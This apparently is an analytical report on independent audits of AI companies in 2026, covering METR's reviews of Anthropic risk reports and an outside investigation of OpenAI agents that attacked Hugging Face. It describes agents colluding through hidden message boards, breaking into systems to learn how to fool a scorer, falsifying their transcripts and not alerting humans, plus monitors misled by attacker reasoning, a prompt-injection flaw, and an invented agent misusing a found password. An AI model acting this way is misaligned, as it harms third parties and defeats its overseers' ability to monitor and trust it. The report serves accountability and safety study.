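Another reason METR avoided comparisons was to keep good relations with the companies. It "made efforts not to invite salient comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety". For example, it reports that the companies' monitoring systems caught many instances of harmful behaviour but were "of variable quality". Its summary of the findings contains no ranking, though a customer choosing between the four companies would want to know whose monitoring was worst.

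METR could name a company when reporting facts that were already public, but it needed the company's consent to attach its name to non-public evidence, which the company could have made anonymous. The public therefore knows which four companies took part and what METR concluded about the group, but can't always tell which company was responsible for a private incident or a weakness.

METR also kept the companies' evidence separate. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about a non-public model, they refer to it by a codename, and even the developer's identity is confidential. These rules are sensible for an organisation that works with competitors, and METR would get much less access without them. But they are designed to stop one company's information from reaching another, and an investigator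 who has to match two companies' records needs some of that information to be shared.

In the pilot, METR could assess each company's agents from that company's own records and then combine the conclusions. It never had to reconstruct an event from one participant's transcripts and another's server logs.

### Anthropic's August risk report

METR's other large body of work in 2026 was reviewing parts of Anthropic's periodic reports, which argue that the risk from Anthropic's models is acceptable. This is closer to a conventional audit, because the company makes a claim and an outsider checks it.

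The practice started with a pilot in 2025. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on redacted and unredacted drafts and other material from the company. METR considered the process a big step towards rigorous scrutiny, but warned that it would not work if a developer tried to game the review.

The review of the February 2026 report was less favourable. Anthropic had argued that its models posed little catastrophic risk from automating AI research, but METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. METR then updated its review to account for changes it expected Anthropic to make, so the review seems to have improved the report. It published both versions of the review with a list of the differences, which lets readers see how its opinion changed.

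Much of the evidence in the February report was private, including internal research tests and a survey of how staff used the models. METR (2026) said that it had not reviewed whether Anthropic was right to leave this evidence out of the public version.

Anthropic published its next risk report on August 14, covering the period up to July 15. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the company raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models pursuing goals their developer did not intend) from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed Model 2, an unreleased model it had no plans to ship.

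Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its argument about misalignment on eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do serious harm unnoticed. Other claims are that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from several kinds of misalignment. The report also lists ways the argument could fail, such as models recognising tests more often than Anthropic believes.

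On October 20, METR researchers published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have redacted the review or vetoed its publication but did neither. METR made only minor changes after getting Anthropic's comments.

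METR's best guess was that Anthropic's risk rating was right, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

These positions are consistent because a model would have to be both able and inclined to cause a catastrophe. Strong evidence that it isn't able is therefore enough to justify a low rating, even if nobody knows what it is inclined to do. METR relied on something close to the first of Anthropic's eight claims and doubted that the evidence for the others was strong enough. But this kind of reassurance stops holding as models improve, and METR had predicted in May that they would improve quickly.

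METR also found that some of the evidence missing from the public version was unfavourable to Anthropic. After seeing examples in the internal report, the reviewers thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They could correct readers' overly favourable impression in general terms, which is a good argument for letting an outsider read the unredacted text.

An auditor who reads only the company's report can find gaps in its argument, but not records that the company has overlooked. In July, for example, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases where Claude models broke into real systems during tests, and found three. While assembling transcripts to share with METR in August, it noticed a set that the search had missed. That set contained a fourth break-in, from January, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity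 incidents* (2026).

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated first pass flagged 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those. The search turned up no further cases as serious as the four.

METR itself hadn't found the missing set. Anthropic checked its records because it had to hand them over, and prompting such checks may be one of the more useful effects of an outside review. However, the larger search still depended on Anthropic's own filters and model.

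### More access, and more redaction

METR got much more evidence for its next project. On November 5 it published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, along with a review of the August report's section on that subject. The *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls the project "high-access". Anthropic shared a private version of the report and extensive other non-public data.

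METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low. But it thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research, which the company had updated since its previous risk report.

METR states in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk with the public, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

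That is a serious reason, because evidence about how Anthropic uses AI to build better AI may well show a competitor how to do the same, and faster competitors could make the risks worse. But a company could give the same reason for withholding almost anything on this subject, and outsiders can't judge whether Anthropic applied it fairly.

METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether any findings depended significantly on it. It used this right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Some redactions were still hard to describe without revealing the redacted information. Much of the hidden evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so another expert who saw it might have reached a different conclusion.

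| METR's work | What METR saw | What the company could do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier Risk Report, May | Best internal models with chains of thought, and non-public information from four companies | Redact or anonymise its own information, or leave silently, but not veto the report |
| Misalignment review, October 20 | Anthropic's internal risk report | Redact or veto the review; it did neither |
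| Automated research review and assessment, November 5 | A private version of the risk report and extensive other data | Redact non-public information; it removed most of the key evidence from the assessment |

The October review, based on a single document, appeared in full. The November assessment drew on far more material, but large parts of it were missing from the published version. The greater access made METR's opinion better informed but harder for anyone else to check. The link between access and missing material may be partly a coincidence, since there are only two cases and their subjects differ, but an assessor with deeper access would probably encounter more trade secrets.

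This is awkward for METR because some of its own staff think publishing evidence is the main point of outside assessments. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues in a personal capacity that it is too early to talk of "verifying" safety claims, because companies' claims are too vague to prove or disprove. She wants outside investigators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can, so that other scientists can form their own views and it is easier to spot an evaluator who is incompetent or too friendly.

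Cotra adds that publication is the main way competing companies learn about each other's safety work. Legal and social barriers make it hard for them to share details privately, and she says attempts to do so have proved very difficult. If so, redactions meant to keep know-how from competitors will sometimes also keep useful safety lessons from them.

### The October proposal

On October 14, six days before the misalignment review came out, METR proposed a more regular way to inform the public about the models companies use internally. It had argued since January 2025 that models can be dangerous before companies release them, so a test just before release may come too late. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* divides the assessment into three investigations.

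**Alignment.** METR would analyse a developer's internal incidents and whether training may be suppressing evidence of worse misalignment. The second is harder because a model that a company penalises for detected cheating may stop cheating or may learn to cheat less visibly, and both outcomes look the same in the finished model. An assessor would need incident records and transcripts, and probably also information about what the company rewarded and penalised during training.

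To assess control, METR would analyse whether a developer's internal agents could cause serious harm without being caught. It would need to know what permissions the agents have and what systems monitor them, because testing the model alone wouldn't show whether anyone would notice what it did. Anthropic and OpenAI have already let METR staff inside to test the monitoring of their internal agents.

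**AI R&D acceleration.** METR would analyse how much automation is speeding up the growth of capabilities inside the company. The November assessment of Anthropic covers this subject and suggests that companies will be most reluctant to publish evidence about it, because it concerns their competitive position.

METR's proposed terms let a company redact secrets but not hide that it has done so. This is stricter than the Frontier Risk Report, where METR left some removals unmentioned. Developers are not obliged to accept the proposal.

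Anthropic has gone furthest towards giving METR this kind of access. On October 15, it announced employee-level access for six METR staff, who also got company hardware and desks. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that Anthropic has no veto over their risk analysis. Work on the misalignment review had started under older terms, and its reviewers did not have this access.

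### Free credits and goodwill

METR takes no money from AI companies, including for its assessments. It is funded mainly by donations, and it can't accept donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. Its supporters include the Audacious Project, several foundations and the UK's AI Security Institute. A small part of its income comes from advising the European AI Office, which regulates the companies METR assesses. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months.

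METR accepts free credits for using the companies' models. A theft in March, which METR (2026) disclosed, showed that these credits are worth a lot. METR could probably pay for more of its computing now that it has $71 million, and it has tested released models from DeepSeek and Qwen without the developers' involvement. But it can't buy access to an unreleased model if the company doesn't want to give it.

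METR acknowledges that its work is affected because it "relies on developing and maintaining strong working relationships with companies". In the Frontier Risk Report, it set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main assessment. Any careful author drops weak claims, but an assessor that depends on companies' goodwill may start to see unflattering claims as weaker than flattering ones. METR says it stands by its conclusions despite these pressures.

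SE Gyges, who writes a newsletter about AI, thinks the problem is much worse than this, and answers "No" to the title question of *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026). METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest, and doubts that METR's staff could meet that standard. Gyges also argues that METR has too few people for the job, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

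METR's published findings count against the idea that it tells Anthropic what it wants to hear. In 2026 it found the conclusion of one risk report poorly supported, called the case against misalignment in another far from adequate, and wrote that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed a warning threshold. Gyges wrote before the last two of these findings. The findings aren't conclusive, because METR agreed with Anthropic's overall risk rating in both reports, and outsiders can't tell whether a less friendly reviewer would have agreed given the same evidence.

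Gyges is right about authority. An AI company can send its embedded evaluators away, which a bank can't do with the supervisors Dario Amodei has compared them to. A reader of the Frontier Risk Report's summary commented that the evaluator "needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." The White House accord may shift that balance a little, because companies that have promised to hire an outside auditor by December 31 now need one, though the accord lets them choose an auditor who asks for less than METR does.

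## The outside investigation of OpenAI's agents and the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI set tens of thousands of AI agents to work on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. It meant them to work in isolation, but about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those took part in an attack on Hugging Face. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16, and that OpenAI contacted the company as a customer the next day to find out whether its own data was safe. OpenAI did not find evidence that its agents were the attackers until July 20, and it publicly admitted this a day later.

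Three outside researchers then investigated what the agents had done. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. Their 91-page report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, came out on August 26, 2026. It records what OpenAI gave them at each stage and how this changed their conclusions.

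The investigation changed the accepted account of the motive. OpenAI had reported in July that the agents broke in to steal answers to the test, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The agents' reasoning indicated that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Within hours of making contact, they had worked out how to produce an answer for any task, but they expected the scorer to check how they had got it. OpenAI wasn't using that check, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting the answers they already had. Investigators could not have determined the motive from Hugging Face's server logs, although the logs could show what the agents took.

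### The terms

METR and OpenAI reached an agreement on July 29, and the investigators started work in OpenAI's offices that evening. They had seven questions to answer:

1. Which models took part, and did OpenAI use them only for testing?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did the agents do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason, and how did their reasoning change?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
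6. Did they work together, and how?
7. Did the test itself contribute to their behaviour?

OpenAI asked for the seventh question. The question is fair because ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of its target programs can't be broken into in the intended way, and an agent given an impossible task can succeed only by cheating. But it directs attention to a test that other people designed, and none of the seven questions is about OpenAI's safeguards.

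Everything else was out of scope, including whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. The investigators also couldn't assess the safeguards, the extent of the security breach, or OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs.

OpenAI also chose the period covered, June 26 to July 13. It began when a model first gained administrator access to the internal software store that agents later used as a message board, and ended with the last significant attack on Hugging Face. These dates left out the unauthorised message boards that agents had used in training since May, and the agents' further break-ins to OpenAI's systems after July 13. Almost all the evidence from the period dates from July 7 or later, and the investigators saw only one transcript from before July 6.

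One important decision in that thinly covered period was to restart evaluations after an outage. The agents' heavy use of the software store caused the outage on July 4. According to OpenAI, it paused a number of evaluations, investigated the problem, replaced the store with a fresh copy, and approved a restart on July 7. The attack grew out of the runs that followed. Hugging Face would presumably like to know whether the restart was reasonable, but the investigators could only record that it happened.

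As usual, METR accepted free credits (about $400,000 worth) but no payment. To use the credits quickly, the investigators also needed OpenAI to raise their limit, which went from 40 million tokens (words or pieces of words) a minute on the first visit to 400 million by the third. OpenAI also switched off filters that had been blocking their analysis because the transcripts were full of hacking. An investigator with the same transcripts and an ordinary customer account would have got much less done in six days.

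OpenAI agreed at the outset that the investigators could give a general description of the scope and terms of their work, but it could redact any other non-public information. Their private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30. The investigators paraphrased other passages and marked the places where they weren't sure what an agent had meant. The limit on quotations makes some conclusions harder to check, because judging whether an agent knew it was doing wrong can depend on its exact words.

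OpenAI also removed some figures, such as the size of the agents' budgets, and some details of how it trained and used the main model. The investigators state that nothing else important to their conclusions is missing. They marked many of the individual cuts, which METR hadn't done in its Frontier Risk Report.

### What each visit added

The original plan was for one two-day visit. OpenAI invited the investigators back twice, and Wijk and colleagues substantially rewrote their report each time.

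| Visit | Evidence | What the investigators could conclude |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July 29–31 | About 80 selected transcripts and 150,000 message-board entries, then about 200 more transcripts and all 1.2 million entries | Nothing with confidence |
| August 5–6 | The same 285 or so transcripts, with time to decode files and trace messages | How agents reasoned about ethics and what kinds of messages they sent, but not how sophisticated their cooperation was |
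| August 15–16 | 1,196 transcripts from a broader search, for a combined total of about 1,300 | How many agents attacked, how their joint projects developed, and that some had altered their own records |

The 1.2 million entries made up just over 70,000 messages and files, because the agents had broken each file into hundreds or thousands of pieces. The investigators received the full set late on the last day of the first visit, when they had almost no time left to use it.

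How OpenAI selected the transcripts mattered as much as how many it provided. It chose the first 285 by searching for signs of the break-in, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems. That is a sensible way to find known attackers, but it can miss agents that contributed in ways nobody thought to search for. For the third visit, OpenAI searched for every ExploitGym agent that had interacted with the main message board during the week of the attack. This simpler rule left less room for judgement about which agents were relevant.

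The 285 transcripts can't show that 700 agents joined the attack. Having only those transcripts also led the investigators to misread some of what they had. They thought "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing in messages, was a stage of one of the agents' projects, until they learned on the third visit that it was an agent's name. That agent had handed out hundreds of assignments, many meant to make cheating look legitimate. The investigators also learned of the altered records only on the third visit, after an earlier search for deception had missed them.

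The investigators had asked for broader data on August 3. OpenAI said assembling it would take substantial additional time, and both sides agreed to go ahead with the existing transcripts as long as the report described what might be missing. The next draft stated that the transcripts contained only a minority of the activity related to the attack. OpenAI checked this, got a similar result, and offered the broader data.

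The investigators' right to describe the gaps seems to have been their best way to get them filled. They couldn't search OpenAI's systems, and nothing obliged the company to give them more. But OpenAI would have been embarrassed if the investigators had said in a published report that most of the attack was missing. A financial auditor's power to issue a qualified opinion puts similar pressure on a company.

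The investigation left some gaps. Around 01:30 UTC on July 12, during the attack, a large fraction of the agents stopped at the same moment, including the attack's main coordinators. The investigators think something outside the agents shut them down, but they don't know what. OpenAI didn't find evidence that its agents were responsible until eight days later. Someone at OpenAI may be able to explain why the agents stopped, which could show whether the attack wound down by luck.

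The investigators used AI to search all the final transcripts for 12 kinds of behaviour, but didn't have time to read and incorporate much of the analysis from three of those searches, including the one on how agents evaded security checks. They also did much of the writing away from OpenAI's offices. In one case they couldn't confirm which agent had given an important order, because they had added that episode to the report after leaving. Auditors who view evidence in reading rooms also can't check it once they leave.

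### How complete were the transcripts?

To estimate how much was missing from the set of transcripts, the investigators drew messages at random from the message board and searched the transcripts for the agent that wrote each one. If an agent's transcript is in the set, it should show the agent writing each of its messages.

On the second visit, the investigators drew 100 messages and found that 15 were about the attack on Hugging Face. They could find the author of only three, and a more detailed search by OpenAI later found six. OpenAI then repeated the test with around 300 messages clearly about the attack and traced a quarter of them. Allowing for authors the search had missed, OpenAI estimated that the transcripts covered about 30% of the activity.

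The results were much better for the 100 messages from the third visit. An AI agent traced 93 of them to the exact action that wrote each one. For six more it found only a likely author, in some cases because the transcript broke off before the message was sent, and it found no author for the last one. The investigators concluded that agents in their set were responsible for "well over 95%" of the activity on the board. Because many transcripts have pieces missing, they estimated that the transcripts recorded a bit over 90% of that activity.

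A sample of 100 can't quite guarantee the first figure. If 5% of the roughly 63,000 messages, or more than 3,000, came from agents outside the set, a random sample of that size would still have about a 4% chance of containing no more than one of them. The sample therefore supports "at least 95%" with reasonable confidence, and anything higher is a best estimate.

The test also counts messages, not agents, so an agent that posted once and then quietly did a lot of damage would be very unlikely to turn up in a sample of 100. The sample came from one message board, but the agents also communicated in other ways, including through files on outside services. OpenAI estimates that the board held at least 95% of the unauthorised messages sent through its software store. The investigators thought this estimate was consistent with what they saw but didn't check it carefully.

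The board might not be intact. By July 19, agents had gained control of the system that held it, and OpenAI copied it on July 20. The investigators saw agents try to delete or edit messages but never saw an attempt succeed. They consider it unlikely that agents materially changed the copy, but can't rule it out.

Despite these limits, this method is one of the most useful in the report. It requires access only to two records of the same events, and it produced a number that OpenAI could check. Without it, the investigators would have had only a general worry that the selection was too narrow.

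### Altered records and AI analysts

Because the agents expected a scorer to read their transcripts, many looked for ways to falsify them. At least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%, contain false entries. All the false entries that Wijk and colleagues noticed were small, obvious tests. They found no case of an agent successfully changing earlier entries, and in the reasoning they saw, the agents wanted to fool the scorer, not people.

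The search for false entries missed some cases that the investigators knew about from other evidence, and better forgeries would be harder to spot. The investigators argue that if any agent had falsified its record on a large scale, they would expect to have seen some medium-scale attempts too. This is plausible, but it relies on the same imperfect search. In their scale, Ghanem and Al-Bander treat logs controlled by a provider as ones the provider could falsify. Here, the agents under investigation could also falsify some entries.

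OpenAI attested that it hadn't redacted the transcripts. The investigators noticed no sign of redaction, but they couldn't compare the transcripts with the originals on OpenAI's systems.

The investigators could not read all of the about 1,300 transcripts themselves, because many ran to millions of tokens. Two million tokens is roughly 1.5 million words, which would take about 100 hours to read at 250 words a minute. The investigators gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, a public OpenAI model, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. They checked what they could by hand, but admit that they had to defer to the model to a substantial extent.

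Sol made mistakes that took the investigators some time to catch. It left a large amount of data out of a draft chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Its analysis also tended to take the attackers' perspective. For example, one agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious code change to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding description, but Sol's write-up didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators had a second Sol agent review the case, its review suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too concerning.

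Sol was also one of the two models in the attack, making up about 5% of the agents. The investigators didn't notice Sol lying to them, but they aren't confident that they would have noticed if it had. A model from another developer would have been a useful check, although using one might have meant sending OpenAI's confidential transcripts to a competitor. OpenAI could have avoided that by running an open-weight model on its own servers.

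Sol shares this weakness with at least one of Anthropic's AI monitors. When Anthropic studied its own models' break-ins, it found that the monitor would have missed the worst case because the attacking model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the systems under attack as simulated.

Errors of this kind most weaken findings that something didn't happen. The evidence for the message board and the attack doesn't depend on Sol's judgement, because the investigators read many messages themselves and Hugging Face recorded the break-in. But the finding that agents only rarely tried to hide from humans depends on Sol noticing and reporting such attempts, so it deserves much less confidence.

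### What METR had asked for

On July 28, the day before the agreement with OpenAI, METR published a proposal for investigating incidents like this one. METR wanted AI companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers lead, or at least review in depth, the investigations of the worst ones. The Decoder lists the access METR thought investigators would need, and most of it goes beyond what OpenAI later gave.

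Anthropic later offered broader terms in some respects. On September 9, it announced that METR would investigate the four break-ins by Claude models during tests.

| METR's proposal | Investigation at OpenAI | Terms Anthropic announced |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | Not possible for the main model | Not mentioned |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments the agents worked in | About 1,300 transcripts, nearly complete for one week | Wide-ranging access, including transcripts from outside the period of the incidents |
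| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers, in some depth | Access to employees, who may share confidential information |
| Search the training data for similar behaviour | Out of scope | Not mentioned |
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site | Eight weeks, with an option to extend |

The main model was a research prototype that OpenAI calls HPIM, short for "highly-persistent internal model". It accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, and said that its own researchers couldn't use it either. This was a reasonable precaution, but it meant the investigators could study only what HPIM had already done.

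Anthropic's study of its own incidents shows what investigators can miss when they have only a transcript. One of its unreleased models broke into other organisations' systems, then stopped when it identified them as real. When Anthropic restarted the model from points in the same transcript, it continued the attack in most of the reruns, so its original restraint may have been luck. Someone who read only the transcript would probably have found that restraint reassuring.

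In a similar case, one of OpenAI's agents vetoed a plan to email a real person because it considered the email social engineering, an attempt to trick someone into helping. If that agent was a copy of HPIM, as most of the agents were, the investigators had no way to find out how often it would make the same choice.

Reruns also help test a model's stated motives. When Anthropic first disclosed three of the break-ins in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it treated them as closer to operational failures because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. By September it had decided that the models' reasoning was biased towards that conclusion, and that it shouldn't have made such strong claims based solely on what the models said they believed. It also published the full transcript of the worst case so that others could check its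 analysis, whereas OpenAI allowed only excerpts.

This is a reason for some caution about the motive for the Hugging Face attack, since the investigators inferred it mainly from what agents wrote. But the agents' actions also support that motive, because the agents already had a way to produce answers and put a great deal of work into disguising where those answers came from.

It isn't clear whether METR has finished its investigation at Anthropic. If the eight weeks began on the day of the announcement, they ended on November 4. The October review by Jurkovic and colleagues and METR's November assessment were separate projects. Anthropic's description of the incident agreement doesn't specify who decides what METR may publish.

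The task at Anthropic should be more manageable. The four incidents involved seven runs by single agents, each lasting about 10 to 34 hours, so people could read far more of the evidence themselves.

### Was the investigation independent?

Some readers of the OpenAI report thought the team was far too small and the questions too narrow. They objected that the investigators couldn't use the model behind most of the attack and had to rely on another model that had taken part in it. One critic argued that nobody should call the report independent, because OpenAI could cut the text and could refuse to let the same people investigate next time. The critic wanted investigators to have the access and editorial freedom of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air accidents in the United States, and wanted a law to compel companies to grant these if they wouldn't do so voluntarily.

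Wijk and colleagues concede part of this. They knew a harsh report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in after the next incident, and write that this affected their judgement calls when drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. They also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They stand by their substantive claims and call the exercise an excellent precedent. METR's proposal had also allowed for narrower first investigations, which could give the public basic facts sooner than a full inquiry.

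The critics are right that OpenAI had too much control over the investigation. A company that chooses which dates and questions an investigation covers can keep its own decisions out of it without redacting anything. The published findings were still harsh. They say that hundreds of agents recognised that the attack was wrong and joined in anyway, and that no agent alerted a human.

The report also gave the public much information that OpenAI's own account, published the same day, left out. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) found that OpenAI's account mostly confirmed what people already knew and lacked reflection on the company's decisions and safety culture. Forlini notes that OpenAI's account omitted the prompt the company gave the agents. Wijk and colleagues at least summarise the instructions, which told agents to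 use only the intended method and warned that they would fail if they used another.

Neither report satisfactorily explains OpenAI's decisions. The company wrote that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". But the outside investigators had no mandate to find out who saw those signals and why nobody acted on them, so a larger team with the same seven questions wouldn't have found out either.

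### Evidence outside OpenAI

OpenAI supplied both of the investigation's main sources, the transcripts and the message board. Other organisations held, or probably held, evidence about the same events:

- **Hugging Face** had records from the servers under attack. Its forensic analysis counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder. On July 29 it published a post-mortem with lines of code and evidence from its systems, which Forlini found more technical than OpenAI's.
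- **Modal**, a cloud provider, hosted a customer's workspace that the agents took over and used as a base for the attack. Modal's own infrastructure wasn't breached, but both it and the customer may have relevant logs.
- **Four other platforms** had accounts whose login details the agents compromised, according to an update from OpenAI.
- **Software suppliers** may know more about the weaknesses the agents exploited. One was a previously unknown flaw in a program for fetching software packages.
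- **The FBI** had heard from Hugging Face before OpenAI realised that its agents were responsible. What the bureau collected isn't public.

The investigators apparently used only published evidence from Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues relied on timelines from Hugging Face and OpenAI for some technical details of the break-in, but they could check one important point against the agents' transcripts. Hugging Face reported cutting off the attackers on July 13, and the transcripts show the agents losing access that day. The investigators mention no private records from Hugging Face, Modal, the other platforms, the suppliers or the FBI in describing their sources. Attacks on targets other than Hugging Face were mostly outside the investigation's scope.

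With Hugging Face's full logs, the investigators could have better tested whether their transcripts were complete, by drawing 100 of the 17,600 actions at random and looking for each one in the transcripts. They had traced only messages, which showed how much of the agents' conversation they had. Tracing actions would have shown how much of the attack the transcripts covered, and might have revealed agents that attacked without posting on the board.

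The logs could also have helped establish when each action took place. OpenAI's transcripts recorded only roughly when each run began and ended, so the investigators had to estimate the times of individual actions from clues in the transcripts. OpenAI retrieved exact times for only 20 actions to help them test their method. If Hugging Face's servers logged the time of each request, as servers normally do, matching even a few hundred requests to the transcripts would have made the sequence of events much more certain.

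Hugging Face's logs would also have provided a check on altered transcripts. The agents had broken into the company's systems, so its logs might have been altered too, but an agent would have had to falsify the logs and transcripts in matching ways to avoid notice.

The July 29 agreement covered only OpenAI's evidence. Hugging Face had good reason to help, and might have shared its logs if someone had asked and its lawyers had agreed. A cloud provider protecting its customer, or the FBI, might not be as willing to share evidence.

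## Investigations that need evidence from several organisations

At least half a dozen organisations probably held evidence about the Hugging Face attack, but the outside investigators had an agreement with only one of them. Everyday uses of AI agents could cause the same problem, because one company often builds the model, another runs the agent, and a third rents out the servers.

The main arrangements for AI audits give an investigator access to one company at a time. Accountants and air-accident investigators can combine evidence from several organisations, but they rely on ownership, contracts or legal powers that AI investigators mostly lack.

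### An invented accident with five organisations

In this invented example, a freight company in Hamburg runs an AI agent that books loading slots at ports. A developer in California built the agent's model. The agent runs on servers that the freight company rents from a cloud host in Ireland. It logs in to the ports' booking systems through a software connector from a supplier in Bengaluru.

One night the agent needs a slot at a port in Brazil, but the port is full. The agent finds an administrator's password in the connector's settings, logs in, and cancels 400 bookings by other shippers to make room. Each organisation has part of the explanation:

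| Organisation | Evidence it holds | What the evidence could show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer | The model, training and test records, and logs of the agent's requests with the raw chain of thought | Whether the model tends to break rules when it can't finish a task |
| Freight company (the deployer) | The agent's instructions, permissions and record of actions | Whether staff told the agent to get a slot at any cost |
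| Host | Network records, and logins to the rented server | Whether an intruder had taken control of the agent |
| Supplier | The connector's source code, past versions and bug reports | Whether the connector came with the password in it |
| Port (the victim) | Server logs, cancelled bookings and password settings | What the agent did, and whether the port was careless with its passwords |

The developer's logs would show the agent reading the password, but not how the password got into the settings. The supplier might have left it there by mistake, or an employee of the freight company might have typed it in. To find out, an investigator would have to compare the settings on the freight company's server with the version the supplier shipped.

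### What investigators need, and who has it

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, set out what it would take to explain an accident like this. They borrow from aviation and other dangerous industries, where investigators look for a chain of causes instead of a single culprit. They sort the causes into three groups:

- **System factors** come from how people built the agent. They include its training data, its standing instructions, and its scaffolding, the code that connects the model to users and tools.
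- **Contextual factors** are the conditions the agent met, such as an unclear task, a tool with too many permissions, or a web page with malicious instructions.
- **Cognitive errors** are failures to notice something, understand it, choose well or act correctly. The term describes behaviour that people can observe and doesn't imply that agents think like humans.

At the port, the password in the settings was a contextual factor and the agent's choice to use it was a cognitive error. If training had rewarded the model for finishing tasks by any means, that would be a system factor. Removing the password would prevent a repeat at this port, but the agent might find another way to break the rules elsewhere.

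Investigators need three kinds of information to tell these causes apart. Activity logs record the inputs and outputs of the model and the other parts of the agent. System documentation explains how the developer trained and changed the model, and investigators may also need access to the same version of the model to rerun the incident. Tool information covers what each tool could do, how the agent got access to it, and what state it was in before and after the incident.

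In Ezell and colleagues' scheme, the model's reasoning, its actions, and metadata such as timestamps help investigators identify all three groups of causes, while the user's prompt helps them identify only contextual factors. The developer may be the only organisation with the raw reasoning.

Ezell and colleagues want incident reports to name the exact model version and the tools, and to include redacted logs. Developers and deployers would keep the complete logs and records of changes for investigators who ask. This is a sensible way to protect private data, but it gives no role to the host, the supplier or the port, which are three of the five organisations in the port example. Users might volunteer some details, such as which accounts they let the agent use.

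Even a simple case can be hard to explain from public information. Researchers found a flaw, called EchoLeak, that let a malicious email make the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot reveal confidential data, and Microsoft fixed it. Ezell and colleagues could tell from public advisories that Copilot's defences had failed, but not whether the model had mistaken the hidden instructions for a real request or had recognised them and followed them anyway. To find out, investigators would need the email as Copilot received it, the model's reasoning, and the change logs for the defences.

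Investigators can also reach different conclusions about the same incident if they have different records. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) describes a hypothetical financial firm whose AI assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product. The company that built the model examines its training data and concludes with high confidence that someone had poisoned it. The financial firm, which has the prompts and logs, finds with medium confidence that a bad entry in its own database wasn't enough to cause the behaviour. The regulator has only the outputs, so it can't tell whether the fault lies in the model or in its inputs.

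Dehghantanha and Homayoun made up both the port case and its findings, so it isn't evidence that real investigators would do this well. But it illustrates their point that the evidence that best explains an incident is often hardest to get for whoever was harmed first. The port would notice the damage first but would see only a series of logins.

### What five arrangements would provide

Suppose the developer has agreed to an AAL-3 audit, signed the White House accord and made an agreement like METR's with OpenAI. Suppose also that its model is subject to the EU's rules on general-purpose AI, and that any of the five organisations may have an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. An investigator could then obtain the following:

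| Evidence from | AAL-3 audit | EU rules on general-purpose models | ISO/IEC 42001 | White House accord | METR-style agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer | All models, logs and documents, and staff interviews | Documents and model access for the Commission; less for outside evaluators | A sample of records, and interviews | Whatever it agrees to show | Agreed transcripts and interviews, and sometimes models |
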